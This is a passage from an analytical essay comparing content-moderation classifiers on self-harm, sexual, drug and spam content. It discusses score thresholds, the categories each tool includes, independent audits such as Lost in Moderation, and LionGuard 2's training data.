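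The published percentages imply that 94 of the 1,500 images showed self-harm. The table gives the results for those images, with counts calculated from the percentages. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen self-harm image higher than a randomly chosen image without self-harm. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system gives 1.

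| System | Self-harm images caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | 1 | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 |
| Rekognition | 61 | About 290 | 17.5% | 64.9% | 0.71 |
| ShieldGemma | 55 | About 530 | 9.4% | 58.5% | 0.68 |

At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's service missed 80 of the 94 self-harm images, although it nearly always scored them higher than the other images. It distinguished violent images from the rest about equally well (AUC 0.94), but caught 69 percent of them at the same threshold. The difference in recall therefore comes mostly from where 0.5 falls on each category's scale. A developer could catch many more self-harm images by lowering the threshold for that category.

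The same remedy would work less well for the other two systems. They caught more self-harm images, but their scores often didn't separate these from other images, so any threshold would produce many errors. The reason could be a lack of suitable training data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that moderation systems have learned mainly from real photographs, but they didn't test this.

The definition of self-harm had a smaller effect. When the researchers counted mild cases as safe, OpenAI's recall rose from 14.9 to 19.7 percent and its precision fell to 80 percent.

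These results are weak evidence of how well the systems recognise self-harm in writing. Pictures of wounds contain no slang, and the annotators didn't have to decide whether an author was asking for help or encouraging others. The images also came from prompts designed to produce disturbing pictures, so they may differ from what people post. The finding about thresholds is more likely to apply to text, because a developer who uses one cut-off for every category can make the same mistake with text.

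OpenAI's own text results don't show a general weakness on self-harm. The areas under the precision-recall curve are 0.95 for sexual content, 0.83 for statements of intent to self-harm, 0.79 for hate and 0.67 for self-harm instructions. Small differences between these scores may only reflect how common each category is in the test data. But OpenAI can label its own traffic, which greatly improved its self-harm classifier in the earlier experiment, and most public datasets have no equivalent source of labelled examples.

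### Categories in current moderation tools

A moderation tool can only score the categories it includes. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a text filter built for the Singapore government, compares the categories of several tools. The table adds Hive's image classes and Perspective's attributes to that list.

| Tool | Sexual | Self-harm | Drugs | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
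| OpenAI moderation | Yes | Yes | Only under "illicit" | No |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | No | Only under "misconduct" | No |
| Google Model Armor | Yes | No | Only under "dangerous content" | No |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Only under crime categories | No |
| LionGuard 2 | Yes | Yes | Only under "misconduct" | No |
| Hive (images) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
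| Perspective | Yes | No | No | On its longer list |

"Only under" means that a broader category might catch some drug posts. A request for instructions on making a drug probably fits "illicit" or "dangerous content", but a post that glorifies getting high may not, because the poster isn't describing a crime or asking for help with one.

Every tool in the table has a sexual category, and most have one for self-harm. None of the text tools has a separate category for drugs, and Perspective is the only one with a score for spam. Most of these tools check the prompts and responses of language models, where spam is less of a concern than on a social network.

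Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective or for higher usage limits after February 2026, and it isn't helping users move to another service before the shutdown. The loss will affect research as well as live moderation. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data for language models. They have published its scores for their 77 toxicity and hate-speech datasets, so researchers can still study how it behaved, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new sexual or spam post.

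LionGuard 2 is a rare case in which outsiders can trace public data into a filter that a government uses. Its 26,207 training texts include 924 from a Reddit dataset that draws on r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, and 294 adult video titles. Tan and colleagues had language models relabel these texts, so the filter didn't simply learn which forum each post came from. But video titles are a narrow example of sexual writing, and a filter trained on them might not recognise an explicit private message.

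### Audits of text services

The largest independent audit of text moderation services doesn't cover sexually explicit, drug-related, self-harm or spam content. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. Their four datasets contain only hate speech or toxic comments, along with harmless texts for comparison.

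The researchers wanted to know whether the services treat eight groups differently, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and disabled people, so they needed texts labelled with the group under discussion. The services often missed hate speech that avoids slurs, and they flagged harmless texts because of words such as "black". Similar errors may affect the neglected categories, for example if a service treats the word "heroin" as proof of a drug offer, but the audit can't show whether they do.

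OpenAI's published comparisons used its own test data along with tweets, posts from a white supremacist forum, toxic Wikipedia comments, and Reddit comments with unreliable labels for erotic content. The outside data covers at most one of the four categories, sexually explicit content. Anyone choosing a service to find self-harm posts has to rely mainly on the company's own figures or run a new test.

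*Lost in Moderation* also shows a threshold problem in text. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75 percent of the hateful texts. It wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, so there was plenty of room to lower the threshold. On another dataset, HateXplain, Google's service had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, which no change of threshold could fix.

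### How much is due to the datasets?

If a shortage of public data were the main cause of weak results, commercial tools should do worse on self-harm than on hate speech. Tan and colleagues tested several tools on BeaverTails, a collection of questions to language models and their answers, and mostly found the reverse:

| Tool | Own self-harm category | F1 on hateful content | F1 on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
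| OpenAI moderation | Yes | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Yes | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | No | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The three tools with a self-harm category did better on self-harm than on hateful content, while Bedrock, which has no such category, did far worse. The pattern was similar on a set of Singaporean texts. How well a tool detects a type of content may therefore depend more on whether the company included a category for it than on how many public datasets exist for it.

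Mismatched category definitions distort this comparison, though. BeaverTails has one category for discrimination and stereotypes and another for hate speech and offensive language. Tan and colleagues counted the first as hateful and the second as insults, so a tool could identify hate speech and still be marked wrong. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 below 0.01 on insults because its nearest category is defamation. BeaverTails also combines drugs with weapons, and the researchers placed that group under general misconduct, so their results don't show how well any tool detects drug content.

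LionGuard 2 provides the best evidence that training data matters. With the same design, Tan and colleagues got an average F1 of 0.80 from Singaporean comments alone, 0.45 from public English datasets alone, and only 0.82 from both together. They left out some public datasets that made the filter worse. Most of the tests used Singaporean language, which favours training on local comments, so the experiment shows the effect of training on the wrong kind of text more than the effect of having too few examples of self-harm or sexual content.

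Better datasets would also do little about missing context if they contained only single posts. On Bluesky, human readers agreed with the moderation service on 91 percent of labelled posts that started a conversation but only 72 percent of labelled replies. The readers saw the replies without the preceding posts and often noted that they needed more context. Missing context may also have affected the earlier test of phone spam filters.

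I think thresholds and missing categories are the better-supported explanations for the failures these audits measured. They account for most of OpenAI's missed self-harm images, all 36 harmful lookalikes on Bluesky and the absence of a drug label there. Poor training data is a plausible cause of the weak scores from Rekognition and ShieldGemma, but outsiders can't confirm it without knowing what those systems were trained on.

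None of these audits measured how much drug-related or self-harm text a working platform misses. Researchers could test this on Bluesky's public stream by collecting text posts without relying on keywords, labelling them using the surrounding conversation as context, and running several classifiers at many thresholds. If the classifiers distinguished harmful posts from harmless ones well but Bluesky had left the harmful ones unlabelled, the fault would lie in its rules or how it uses the tools. If no classifier could distinguish them, even with the conversation included, poor training data would be a more likely cause.
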